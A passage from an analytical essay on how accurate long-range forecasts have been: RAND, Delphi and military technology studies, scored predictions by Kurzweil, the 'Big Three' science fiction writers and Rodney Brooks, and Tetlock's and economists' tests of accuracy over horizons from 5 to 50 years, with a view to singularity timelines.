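Here too, forecasts about information did better. Those about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, protection and vehicles, a statistically significant difference. Albright found a similar gap with different forecasts and judges, so it is probably real, but neither study established its cause.

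Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, repeat the figure of "76% or better" and recommend such forecasts for planning NATO's research. They had preferred to combine several sources because one exceptional forecaster could raise expectations too far, which is a risk with the scored predictions of individuals such as Kurzweil. But the 2018 paper counts only what its sources predicted, not the important technologies they missed, and Kott and Perconti themselves regard such omissions as an equally serious failure.

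### Why the success rates are not comparable

| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mullins, RAND forecasts | 61 | 10 or more | Event within the stated range or within 30% of the horizon | 18% |
| Mullins, all technology forecasts | 128 | 10 or more | Same rule | 37% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Up to 10 | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
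| | | 11 or more | Same rule | 14% |
| Albright | 100 | 33 | Average rating of 2 or better | About 45% |
| Yokoo, Japan's first five surveys | 4,320 | Up to 30 | Fully or partly realised by 2009, whatever the predicted date | About 70% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20 to 30 | Technology exists by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

The forecasters in this table took on tasks of very different difficulty, so the table should not be read as a ranking of them. The RAND panels considered personality drugs and control over heredity. Some of the military forecasts described modest steps, such as a drone that carries a laser designator. Another military forecast was that electromagnetic guns would not be available on any ground or air platform, which would come true if engineers made no progress.

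The measured success rate depends heavily on how much error in timing the scoring allows. In the 2018 data, 152 of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's main analysis (36%) came true within the allowed window, and another 84 came true outside it. A rule that ignored timing, like the one in the Japanese surveys, would have raised the success rate to 56%.

Researchers also differ in how they count partly correct forecasts. Kott and Perconti's average of 76% becomes 73% if only scores above one half count as successes, and 81% if a score of exactly one half counts too. It rises to 89% if every forecast that pointed towards a promising and active area of research counts. The last figure may be useful to a research manager, but it is much less useful for judging dates, because a technology can remain promising for decades without arriving.

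When a forecast is vaguely worded, its score depends even more on the judge's interpretation. The RAND panel predicted that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available by 2000. Gordon called this a big miss, presumably because he had a single broad treatment in mind. Mullins pointed out that vaccines against individual diseases had existed since the early 1900s, so on another reading the forecast was already true when the panel made it. A RAND forecast about lightweight rocket weapons for soldiers had the same problem, since the bazooka dates from 1942.

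RAND's prediction that weather forecasts would become reliable shows how much the rule for scoring matters, even when the judges agree on the facts. Suppose they agree on a standard of reliability that meteorologists first met in 1985.

| Rule | Question for the judge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 30% rule applied to the median of 1975 | Did it happen between about 1972 and 1978? | Failure |
| Panel's own range | Did it happen between 1972 and 1988? | Success |
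| Partial credit at the target date | How much of it existed by 1975? | Anything from 0 to nearly 1 |
| Realised at any time | Has it happened by now, at least partly? | Success |

The verdict also depends on the assumed standard of reliability. If meteorologists met that standard only in 1990, the forecast would fail on the panel's own range as well. Gordon avoided this problem by listing "more reliable weather forecasts" among his hits. Adding "more" makes the forecast much easier to satisfy, because any improvement since 1964 is enough.

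### Obstacles to learning from old forecasts

Muehlhauser had hoped to use such studies to judge how far to trust long-range forecasts, but he concluded that it is difficult to learn much from them. The table lists his seven reasons and shows whether a forecast about a measurable indicator would avoid each problem.

| Obstacle | How it appears in past studies | With a measurable indicator |
|---|---|---|
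| Imprecise wording | "High-IQ machines" by 2000 | Mostly removed |
| Missing records | Sources disagree about how many Americans were 14 or older in 2000 | Reduced while someone maintains the series |
| No stated confidence | Forecasters write "likely" or nothing at all | Remains unless the forecaster adds probabilities |
| No baseline | Nobody recorded what a simple method would have predicted | Removed if past values exist |
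| Weak incentives | Nobody planned to check the forecasts | Remains |
| Unclear reasons for accuracy | Different methods answered different questions | Remains unless methods compete on the same series |
| Doubtful relevance | Old questions differ from the ones people now ask | Remains |

Some old forecasts were precise enough to check. One from 1980 predicted a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, and one from 1972 predicted that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would be at 380 parts per million by the same year. Scoring even these forecasts requires a rule about near misses. The carbon dioxide concentration was about 370 parts per million in 2000 and reached 380 about five years later. The 1972 forecast missed, but it would pass the 30% rule, which allows an error of more than eight years on a 28-year forecast.

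A 1964 forecast said that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser noted that this could have come true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. The forecast of high-IQ machines is just as hard to judge. If beating people at chess is enough, it came true before 2000, but few people would now describe a chess program as generally intelligent.

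A forecaster who predicts a value in a published data series avoids most of these arguments. The series also provides a baseline, since anyone can extend its past trend. But the series helps only as long as it lasts. Some forecasts in Mullins's sample concern Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, and others use gross national product, which had fallen out of use by the time she checked them. AI indicators may become obsolete faster, as METR's original tasks did when models became too capable for them.

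A single-number forecast doesn't include how sure the forecaster was. Statistical methods such as Farmer and Lafond's random walk can help, because they produce a range of outcomes along with a central forecast. But people who forecast an indicator may have little reason to care about accuracy if nobody intends to check. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, neither the organisations behind the best-known long-range studies nor their funders ever scored them.

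The most serious obstacle for singularity forecasts is that past forecasts may not be relevant to them. Even 30 years of correct forecasts of computing prices would be little evidence about whether machines can take over research. Muehlhauser thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's experiments on political forecasting, which included some 25-year questions, came closest to avoiding the other obstacles, but he was unsure how much they implied for forecasts on other subjects.

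### Trend methods and expert judgment

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts from quantitative methods, such as extrapolating a measured trend, were the most accurate. Expert forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, even if not on time. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. This seems plausible, since an engineer can recognise that a device is feasible without knowing how long it will take to build, while a trend line gives a date for each level of performance. Expert forecasts may also have come true more often because the experts in the sample chose safer predictions.

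The experts' advantage did not reappear in the 2018 study. The table uses that study's main analysis, which leaves out 12 forecasts that missed by more than 23 years. The table also omits two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Forecasts | Came true at any time | Came true on time | Average error when it came true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 67% | 49% | 5.4 years |
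| Qualitative trends | 36 | 69% | 42% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 107 | 59% | 38% | 5.0 years |
| Scenarios | 128 | 50% | 31% | 6.7 years |
| Expert judgment | 58 | 33% | 17% | 10.1 years |

Expert judgment ranked last at predicting both whether events would happen and when. But nearly all of the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study, and about half of the quantitative ones came from a single United Nations projection of urban and rural population. The comparison is therefore largely between guesses about scientific breakthroughs and population projections, so it can't separate the effect of the forecasting method from the effect of the subject, which is Muehlhauser's sixth obstacle.

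The average timing error can also mislead because it leaves out predicted events that have yet to happen, including those that will arrive latest. Expert forecasts that did come true did so about six years early on average, which makes the experts look too cautious. If a panel predicted ten inventions for 2000, and three appeared in 1994 while seven have yet to appear, the panel would look six years too pessimistic by this measure.

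Trend methods can miss a change in the growth rate, a weakness that matters more for a singularity. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, plotted a measure of firepower for weapons from medieval bows to modern tanks. It doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards. Kott argues that such regularities can make numerical performance easier to forecast than new features. Yet someone who extended the older trend from 1830 to 1890 would have had no sign in it of the coming change and would have expected firepower to double. At the new rate it grew 16-fold, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of eight.

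Expert panels don't reliably foresee discontinuous advances either. In Japan's sixth Delphi survey, experts expected scientists to clone livestock from ordinary body cells in 2015. They answered just before February 1997, when researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned this way. Yokoo blames the Delphi method's reliance on the median answer, which hides the views of a far-sighted minority, and considers the method generally unsuited to predicting such advances. Publishing the full range of answers would preserve those views, but readers would still need a way to tell beforehand which minority was right.

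## Scored predictions of individual futurists

People who score individual futurists have most often chosen Ray Kurzweil, because he derives dated predictions from measured trends. Estimates of how often he was right range from 7% to 86%, which is his own figure.

### Kurzweil's method

Kurzweil began collecting data on technology around 1980 to time his own inventions, because he thought most inventions failed by arriving too early or too late. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) writes that the price and capacity of information technologies follow smooth exponential curves, even through wars and recessions. He extends such a curve to a future year, works out what a given sum will buy then, and describes the products and habits he expects to follow. These descriptions depend on his judgment about engineers, companies and customers as well as on the curve.

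He applies the method only to information technologies, so it doesn't cover trends such as the number of blades on a razor. But he holds that medicine became an information technology once scientists could read genomes, and this led him to make a bold forecast about life expectancy. In 2001 he wrote that it was rising by almost half a year every year, and would rise by more than a year every year within ten years.

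The software engineer Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of several futurists in 2022, found that the actual gain in 2001 was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. The curve had been roughly straight or flattening since 1950. Luu similarly criticizes Kurzweil for looking at the shape of the curve in computing and not at the engineering behind it, when undergraduate courses were already teaching that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the same gains in speed.

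### Why the scores range from 86% to 7%

Most of the scoring concerns *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), in which Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019 and later years.

| Scorer | Predictions | Target year | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 108 | 2009 | Correct, or due within a few years | 94% |
| Kurzweil, second count | 147 | 2009 | Same | 86% |
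| Armstrong, nine volunteers | 172 | 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% |
| Armstrong, second group | 172 | 2009 | Same | 30% |
| Armstrong, 34 volunteers | 105 | 2019 | Same | 24% |
| Luu | 59 | 1985 to 2019 | True as written, in every part | 7% |

In his second count, Kurzweil rated 115 predictions as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. By "essentially correct" he meant that they would come true within a few years, which he thought fair because he had made his predictions by decade. Counting these 12 as correct adds only eight percentage points to his score, so it explains little of the gap between his score and everyone else's.

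His generous reading of his own predictions explains more. He had predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct partly because people carried phones and music players in their pockets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, and he rated this essentially correct after counting the printer on the desk and noting that each processor was starting to contain several "computers".

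IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), by the science journalist John Rennie, argues that such readings leave few predictions that could count as wrong. For example, Kurzweil defended "three-dimensional chips are commonly used" as true in 2009, although a market survey expected such chips to make up only about 6% of the non-memory chip market by 2015. Other futurists also score themselves highly. In the blog post *More on Technological Forecasting Accuracy*, one rates 66% of their own forecasts about 2025 as correct and 22% as essentially correct.

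Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, had volunteers rate Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle (Armstrong 2013, *Assessing Kurzweil*). The nine volunteers he recruited directly rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. For a second group, recruited through a volunteering website, the figures were 30% and 57%. Few people rated the whole list. Luu counted 506 ratings in the data, about three per prediction, so the difference between the groups may reflect which volunteers happened to rate which predictions.

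The follow-up for 2019 is better evidence. It drew 3,078 ratings from 34 people, 24 of whom rated all 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports totals of 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The standard deviation of the ratings for a single prediction averaged 0.97 points, where 0 means everyone agreed and 2 means an even split between "true" and "false". Only five predictions got the same rating from everyone who rated them, and all five were rated false.

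Luu objects that these percentages are shares of ratings, not of predictions. A prediction that half the assessors call true and half call false adds equally to both totals. When Luu averaged the ratings for each of the 105 predictions, only 3 (about 3%) rounded to "true", 32 rounded to "false", and 70 fell in between. Averaging pulls disputed predictions towards the middle of the scale, so the 3% includes only predictions that almost every assessor accepted, and the rest should not all be counted as failures.

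Luu's figure of 7% comes from a different list. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited Wikipedia's summary of Kurzweil's predictions to support the 86% claim. Luu graded that summary and found 4 of 59 predictions correct, or 7 of 62 if some doubtful cases are included. Many of the predictions in the summary are for 2019, whereas Kurzweil's 86% covers only those for 2009.

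Luu also required every part of a prediction to be true. Kurzweil expected "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" to be in wide use by 2019, and Luu marked this wrong because of the "and", although neural networks had become the dominant method in AI. If predictions have four independent parts, each with a 60% chance of being right, a judge who scores the parts separately will report about 60% accuracy, and one who requires all four to be right will report about 13%.

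Armstrong's figures are the fairest of these, since his assessors had no stake in the result and the scale allowed for partial success. But they don't measure insight. For the 2019 round, he told assessors to ignore how obvious a prediction was.

### Computing power and daily life

If Kurzweil's curves are as reliable as he believes, his predictions of measured quantities should be more accurate than his predictions of how people would live. The table gives examples of each.

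| Prediction | Year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Measured quantities* | | |
| $1,000 buys a trillion calculations per second | 2009 | Right |
| Top supercomputer reaches 20 quadrillion operations per second | 2009 | About three years late |
| $4,000 (in 1999 dollars) buys 20 quadrillion calculations per second | 2019 | Short by a factor of more than 1,000 in one comparison |
| *Consequences* | | |
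| People mainly use portable computers | 2009 | Right, judging by sales |
| Software does the teaching while teachers attend to motivation | 2009 | Wrong |
| Paper books and documents are almost obsolete | 2019 | Wrong |
| Fully convincing virtual touch is widely available | 2019 | Wrong; everyone who rated it agreed |
| Privacy remains a major political issue despite strong encryption | 2019 | Right; second-best average rating |

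The scored predictions did well ten years ahead but badly twenty years ahead. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares Kurzweil's prediction of computer speed with an Apple desktop that cost over $10,000 and performed about 11 trillion operations per second. He had predicted about 1,800 times that speed from a machine costing about $6,000 in 2019 money. The comparison is rough, because a computer built around graphics processors would have given more speed for the money.

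Kurzweil's two price predictions together require computing per dollar to grow 5,000-fold between 2009 and 2019, which means doubling about every ten months. Costs had fallen nearly that fast between 1985 and 1995, according to Nordhaus's figures, but between 2006 and 2015 the cost of computing on graphics processors took 2.1 years to halve. At that pace, computing per dollar grows only 27-fold in ten years. Kurzweil missed because he extrapolated from one of the fastest periods on record. He believed that progress accelerates, so he had no reason to expect a slowdown.

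Luu left most of the computing predictions unscored, arguing that "calculations per second" means little unless the calculations are specified, so the 7% score is almost entirely for predictions about the consequences of computing progress. Several of the correct predictions also owed little to accelerating progress. One was that the world economy would keep growing without a global collapse, and another was that deaf people would widely use cochlear implants, whose use had kept rising slowly.

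Some of Kurzweil's predictions about software were more accurate than the hardware trend they relied on. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that live captions and usable translation apps had arrived only shortly before 2019, and doubted that anyone in 1999 could have predicted them by extrapolating progress in language software. Kurzweil's 1999 book also predicted that carbon nanotubes would replace silicon as the main material for computing by 2019, which did not happen.

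A futurist can predict a cost trend correctly and still be wrong about its consequences. In 1998, Patrick Dixon correctly predicted that phone lines would get cheaper, and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. Households bought mobile phones instead. Dixon had also predicted the spread of mobile phones, but had not worked out how it would affect the number of phone lines in homes.

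### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky wanted to know how well thoughtful people predict the future when they have not become famous for being right. He asked Arb Research, a small research group, to score Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction. Arb used only their nonfiction. In about eight weeks it gathered 475 documents, roughly a third of that nonfiction, and graded hundreds of predictions as right, wrong, or either ambiguous or a near miss.

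Arb also rated how difficult each prediction had been:

| Difficulty | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Already generally known |
| 2 | Expert consensus |
| 3 | Speculative, but in line with a trend |
| 4 | Beyond the trend, or oddly detailed |
| 5 | Prescient, with no trend to go on |

Karnofsky looked at predictions reaching at least 30 years ahead. Asimov and Clarke were each right about half the time, and Heinlein closer to 35%. Karnofsky found many of Asimov's hits impressive and counted only one miss among his most difficult predictions. Clarke's predictions were often technical points about rockets that were hard to judge, and several of Heinlein's hits were safe bets, such as that nobody would achieve time travel. Karnofsky called the overall record "fine". Leech (2022) similarly wrote in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, the summary of Arb's own report, that the writers "weren't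 great, but weren't terrible either".

Luu disputes both the grading and the conclusion. Karnofsky's hit rates leave out near misses, which Luu would count as misses. A writer with 45 hits, 45 misses and 10 near misses would have a hit rate of 50% under Karnofsky's rule and 45% under Luu's. Some of the hits were hardly predictions. For example, Arb graded a passage as unambiguously right when it only asked whether computers might make professional sport less interesting. Grading can also be too harsh. One reader objected that a grader had marked one of Heinlein's 1949 predictions wrong by assuming that it referred to mass space travel.

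Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about Kurzweil, whose record Karnofsky places between "mediocre" and "fine". Karnofsky compares the combined share of true and weakly true ratings with the combined share of false ones, while Luu counts only predictions rated "true" as correct.

Luu also reviewed the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Apart from Kurzweil, only Dixon (10%) and the physicist Michio Kaku (3%) had made enough precise predictions for Luu to calculate an accuracy rate. The others' predictions were too vague or concerned dates still far off. Luu concluded that futurists with one big idea and a shallow knowledge of many subjects do badly, while people with deep knowledge of one field do better. His examples of such experts include the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right. But Luu acknowledges that he chose these experts because he remembered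 them as accurate, so the comparison can't show that expertise made the difference.

Luu accepts that the three writers did clearly better than the futurists he reviewed, even under his stricter rule. He objects mainly to Karnofsky's argument that if casual guesses did tolerably well, forecasts of transformative AI based on thousands of hours of work deserve to be taken seriously. Luu replies that effort doesn't help when the crucial input is a guess. In one model that Karnofsky relies on, the probability of transformative AI ranges from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing becomes after 2025, and Luu sees little support for the figure used in the model.

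I would not call the writers' record evidence of skill, because nobody has compared it with a simple baseline. Karnofsky judged how difficult the predictions were by reading them. He is right that the record doesn't show long-range forecasting to be hopeless, but it gives little support to anyone's predicted dates. Scientific American graded Asimov's 1964 predictions separately and found that nearly every technology takes longer to arrive than science fiction writers imagine.

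### A sceptic's scorecard

Some less optimistic forecasters also score their own predictions. On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had spent decades at MIT and founded several robot companies, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every January until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that they had held up well, though he had been slightly too optimistic.

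Brooks gave most of his predictions as "no earlier than" a certain year, some as "by" a certain year, and a few as not before 2050. Brooks (2023), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, explains that a "no earlier than 2019" prediction counts as right if the event had not happened by the end of 2018, even if it never happens. A forecast of "no change" would have been equally right about every such event, so these hits show little skill against that baseline.

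Brooks's predictions were more accurate than the industry's forecasts. He tracks 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none of those had come true.

The "by" predictions are a harder test, and his results are mixed. He expected the next big thing in AI to emerge between 2023 and 2027 from work that researchers had already published. Large language models fit this well, though he admits he had no idea what the next big thing would be and was lucky with the date. He expected two American companies to launch people into orbit by 2022, but the second did not do so until 2024. He also expected weekly tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026, but there were only seven in 2025.

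Rodney Brooks's most disputed prediction concerns driverless taxis. In 2018 he wrote that no major US city would have a service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He acknowledged that by January 2025 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this, but he refuses to count it because remote staff help the cars when they have trouble and the cars choose where to stop.

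Brooks can argue that his prediction holds under Luu's literal rule, because stopping points that the car chooses are not arbitrary. But he shouldn't be allowed to save it by narrowing the word "driverless" if Kurzweil can't save a prediction by stretching the word "computer". A reader in 2018 would have taken Brooks to mean that nobody in San Francisco could hail a car with no driver in it until the 2030s, and by that reading he was wrong by about eight years. He also fails under the 30% rule that Mullins used, which allows an error of about four years on a 14-year forecast. Kurzweil's supercomputer prediction, which was three years late on a ten-year forecast, would just pass.

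Brooks also failed to foresee a trend that anyone could have measured, the growth in flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. It had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times by January 2026, growth he puts at 38% a year for eight years. He had also predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. That prediction looks safe, since the share was still under 11% in late 2025, but Brooks calls it far too optimistic because he had expected the share to be much closer to 30% by then.

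### The dates still open

Kurzweil's best-known near-term prediction is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet on the prediction with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules the two negotiated, and it has three years to run.

In 2010, many AI researchers and neuroscientists thought Kurzweil's date was highly unrealistic, but it no longer looks that way. Even Brooks wrote in 2023 that the new language models had gone well past the old comparisons with the test. If Kurzweil wins, his method would still deserve less credit than the date suggests, because he wrongly expected researchers to get there by reverse-engineering the human brain.

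Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would appear between 2005 and 2030, a window with four years left. No such machine appeared before 2005, as he predicted. Whether one exists now depends on the standard used. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, but the models that Epoch AI tested fell short of the standard it sets for its employees. Nothing has yet made the world as unpredictable as Vinge expected. He also proposed that a levelling-off of hardware in the early 2000s would be a sign that machine intelligence was out of reach. That sign has proved misleading, because processor speeds stalled at about that time but AI kept improving.

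In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would come in 2045, which is now 19 years away. His record suggests two ways of adjusting that date. It becomes 2055 if his predictions tend to come true ten years late, or 2085 if everything takes twice as long as he expects. Armstrong proposed scoring the 2019 predictions again in 2029 and 2039, which would help to show which pattern holds.

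Brooks's remaining predictions suggest slower progress than Kurzweil's. He expects no robot to seem as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, and none to understand its own existence as a six-year-old does before 2050. A machine could surpass people at research without having either ability, so Brooks and Kurzweil could both be right.

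## How accuracy changes between 5 and 100 years ahead

Kurzweil and Brooks mostly gave dates without probabilities, and on different subjects at different horizons, so researchers can't use their records to measure how quickly accuracy falls at longer horizons. Measuring that requires asking people the same questions at several horizons and waiting for the longest one to pass. Philip Tetlock, whose experiments Muehlhauser thought came closest to a usable test, has now done this over 25 years.

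### Nuclear weapons and borders

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists how likely certain countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about border changes and secessions. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports the scores. The 1988 group had 13 people, including four specialists in nuclear proliferation. The 1997 group had 34, including 11 specialists in proliferation and nine in border disputes.

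The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, to give long-range forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. A subject qualified only if between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years. They also left out countries that nobody expected to build nuclear weapons, such as Iceland.

The table gives Brier scores, which are the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Of the two baselines, one always forecasts no change, and the other always gives the true share of cases that changed, which nobody could have known in advance.

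| Subject | Years ahead | Cases that changed | Specialists | Generalists | True share | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| | 25 | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| | 10 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| | 25 | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

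Errors were larger for forecasts further ahead on both subjects. On borders, forecasters beat the true-share baseline by about a third at five and ten years, but by only about 12% at 25 years, and specialists had no advantage. On nuclear weapons, specialists' error at 25 years was still half the baseline's.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, also reports the AUC, which measures how well people ranked the countries. For nuclear status, it fell from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25 years among specialists, and from 0.93 to 0.89 among generalists. For borders, it fell from 0.86 to 0.75. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb has well-defined requirements, whereas borders change for many unrelated reasons.

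The high AUC of 0.97 after 25 years depends on only three events, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in the period. Specialists gave these three average probabilities of 71% to 75% over 25 years, compared with 51% to 54% from generalists. The specialists also gave Iran 52%. When the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb, the specialists' advantage grew slightly. It shrank slightly but remained when they assumed an arms race that also included Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya.

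Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The samples were small, and the researchers measured expertise mainly by asking people about their own careers. Forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to write zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. The questions were also easy, and the period was calm.

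The researchers nevertheless extended their fitted error curves to 100 years. On these curves, soon after year 50, border forecasts become no better than always answering 50%, while the nuclear specialists' forecasts are still better than that at 100 years. Each curve is fitted to only three horizons, and always answering 50% is a poor rule for rare events, so the result is weak evidence about forecasting skill at 100 years.

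### Economic averages over 10, 25 and 50 years

Economic records are long enough to test 50-year forecasts made by a statistical model. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2026) uses ten variables, including growth in GDP per person, inflation and interest rates. The working-paper version (Lunsford and West, 2024) gives the details and the 50-year results. Each variable covers between seven and 18 countries, for a total of 136 series of roughly 150 years each.

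In a hindcast, six models each started with 48 years of data and forecast the average value over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. The starting point then moved forward one year at a time, with new forecasts at each step, until the data ran out.

Each forecast was a range that should contain the outcome 68% of the time if the model is well calibrated. The table shows the best simple model for two kinds of variable. Each cell gives the share of outcomes inside the range for the median series, with the spread across the middle half of the series in brackets.

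| Variable | Model | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tends to return to an average, such as GDP growth | Moves part of the way back each year | 70% (61–80%) | 66% (53–78%) | 54% (28–80%) |
| Drifts, such as interest rates | Random walk | 70% (58–77%) | 72% (39–84%) | 78% (44–89%) |

Lunsford and West judged these models reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, though for drifting variables at 25 years they relied partly on a check of the whole distribution. They found no well-calibrated model at 50 years.

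A model can pass this test without being very informative, because the test doesn't measure the width of the range. Suppose one forecaster says that a country's growth will average between 1.8% and 2.2%, and another says between −1% and 5%. If each is right 68% of the time across many countries, both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first is of much use to a pension planner. At 25 years ahead, the random walk's ranges for drifting variables were typically 6.5 times as wide as those of the simplest model, which treats every year as independent.

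Lunsford and West therefore also used a score that penalises width. The score is the width of the range plus 6.25 times the distance by which the outcome fell outside it, so lower is better. A range of 1% to 3% scores 2 if growth turns out to be 2.5%, and 2 + 6.25 × 0.4 = 4.5 if growth is 3.4%. At 25 years, the random walk's score for drifting variables was typically 17% better than the simplest model's, so the benefit of its wider ranges outweighed the penalty for width. For variables that return to an average, the better-calibrated model scored about the same as the simplest one.

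The 50-year result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a 150-year series contains only two 50-year forecasts that don't overlap. If the two are independent, even a perfectly calibrated model has a 10% chance that both outcomes fall outside its intervals and a 46% chance that both fall inside. Coverage would therefore vary widely between series whether or not the model was good. Adding countries helps less than their number suggests, because world wars and the inflation of the 1970s affected many of them at once. Nobody has yet shown that 50-year forecasts are reliable, though these data don't rule it out.

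These models also base the width of their forecast ranges on past variation, so even a well-calibrated model would assign almost no probability to growth faster than any economy has achieved before. An economic singularity requires such growth.

### Why comparing different questions misleads

Much more data exists for horizons of up to a few years. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped lead, measured AUC as its questions approached their closing dates. According to Muehlhauser, ordinary volunteers were no better than chance about 375 days ahead. The project's best performers, called superforecasters, were well above chance at that distance and about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser thought these results were compatible with a fairly slow decline in accuracy at longer horizons.

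Differences in the questions explain why volunteers couldn't beat chance one year ahead, while Tetlock's generalists had an AUC of 0.89 at 25 years. Many people can tell that Pakistan is more likely than Sweden to test a bomb, but even people who follow the news may do little better than chance on a question about next year's politics.

The blogger niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, showed how this problem distorts larger data sets. The analysis covered about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, two websites used mostly by hobbyists. The longest Metaculus forecast reached almost four years ahead and the longest on PredictionBook about ten. The results depended on what was compared:

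| Comparison | Metaculus | PredictionBook |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts together | Slightly less accurate at longer range | Slightly more accurate at longer range |
| One question against another | No clear relation | Slightly more accurate on longer questions |
| Early and late forecasts on the same question | Less accurate at longer range | Less accurate at longer range |

The rows can conflict when the mix of questions changes with distance. Suppose forecasts on a close election score 0.24 a year ahead and 0.16 a month ahead, while forecasts on whether Norway will build a bomb score 0.01 ten years ahead and 0.001 one year ahead. Accuracy falls with distance on both questions. But if a website's short-range questions are mostly about elections and its long-range questions are mostly about Norway, its average score will improve with distance. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's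 paradox.

Comparing forecasts on the same question removes this problem but leaves another. Many questions are about whether something will happen by a fixed date, and the time left for it to happen keeps shrinking. Suppose an earthquake has a 50% chance of striking within a year, and the risk is the same every day. With a month left and no earthquake so far, the chance of one by the deadline is 5.6%. A forecaster's scores will improve, although she has learned nothing about predicting earthquakes.

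niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become as good as random guesses. One type of curve put this at 3.6 years for Metaculus and 18 years for PredictionBook, and another put it at 75 days and less than one day. Since the answer depends so heavily on the curve, these data can't provide a limit.

Bernard, at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, avoided some of these difficulties by using data from eight randomised trials. The trials tested measures such as cash grants and deworming in poor countries, and followed participants for 5 to 20 years. Bernard used a statistical method to predict the later effects from the earlier ones. The method could forecast the same 10-year effect from two years of data and again from six, so the horizon changed while the question stayed the same.

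After correcting for a general tendency to underestimate benefits, Bernard found that the squared error, with effects measured in standard deviations, rose by only 0.0009 a year. The 95% interval ran from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are compatible with no increase and also with an increase more than three times the estimate.

The estimate also gives a rule for how much to trust a distant forecast. In Bernard's model, someone who starts out expecting no effect should give the forecast a weight of

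0.054 / (0.054 + 0.0009·t)

where t is the number of years ahead and 0.054 is the variance of true effects across the trials. The weight is 75% at 20 years and about 38% at 100. With the upper estimate of 0.0031, it is only about 15% at 100 years. Bernard calculated that it would take 561 years to fall to 10%, but changing the shape of the curve moved that figure to anywhere between 68 and 13,276 years.

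The formula assumes that squared error grows linearly with the horizon, whereas in the model of technology costs the error in the trend itself grows with the square of the horizon. Trials that run for 20 years are also unusual, because researchers are more likely to keep following people when the early effects were large. An estimate based on deworming and cash grants may also be of little use for forecasting AI.

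### What is different about a century

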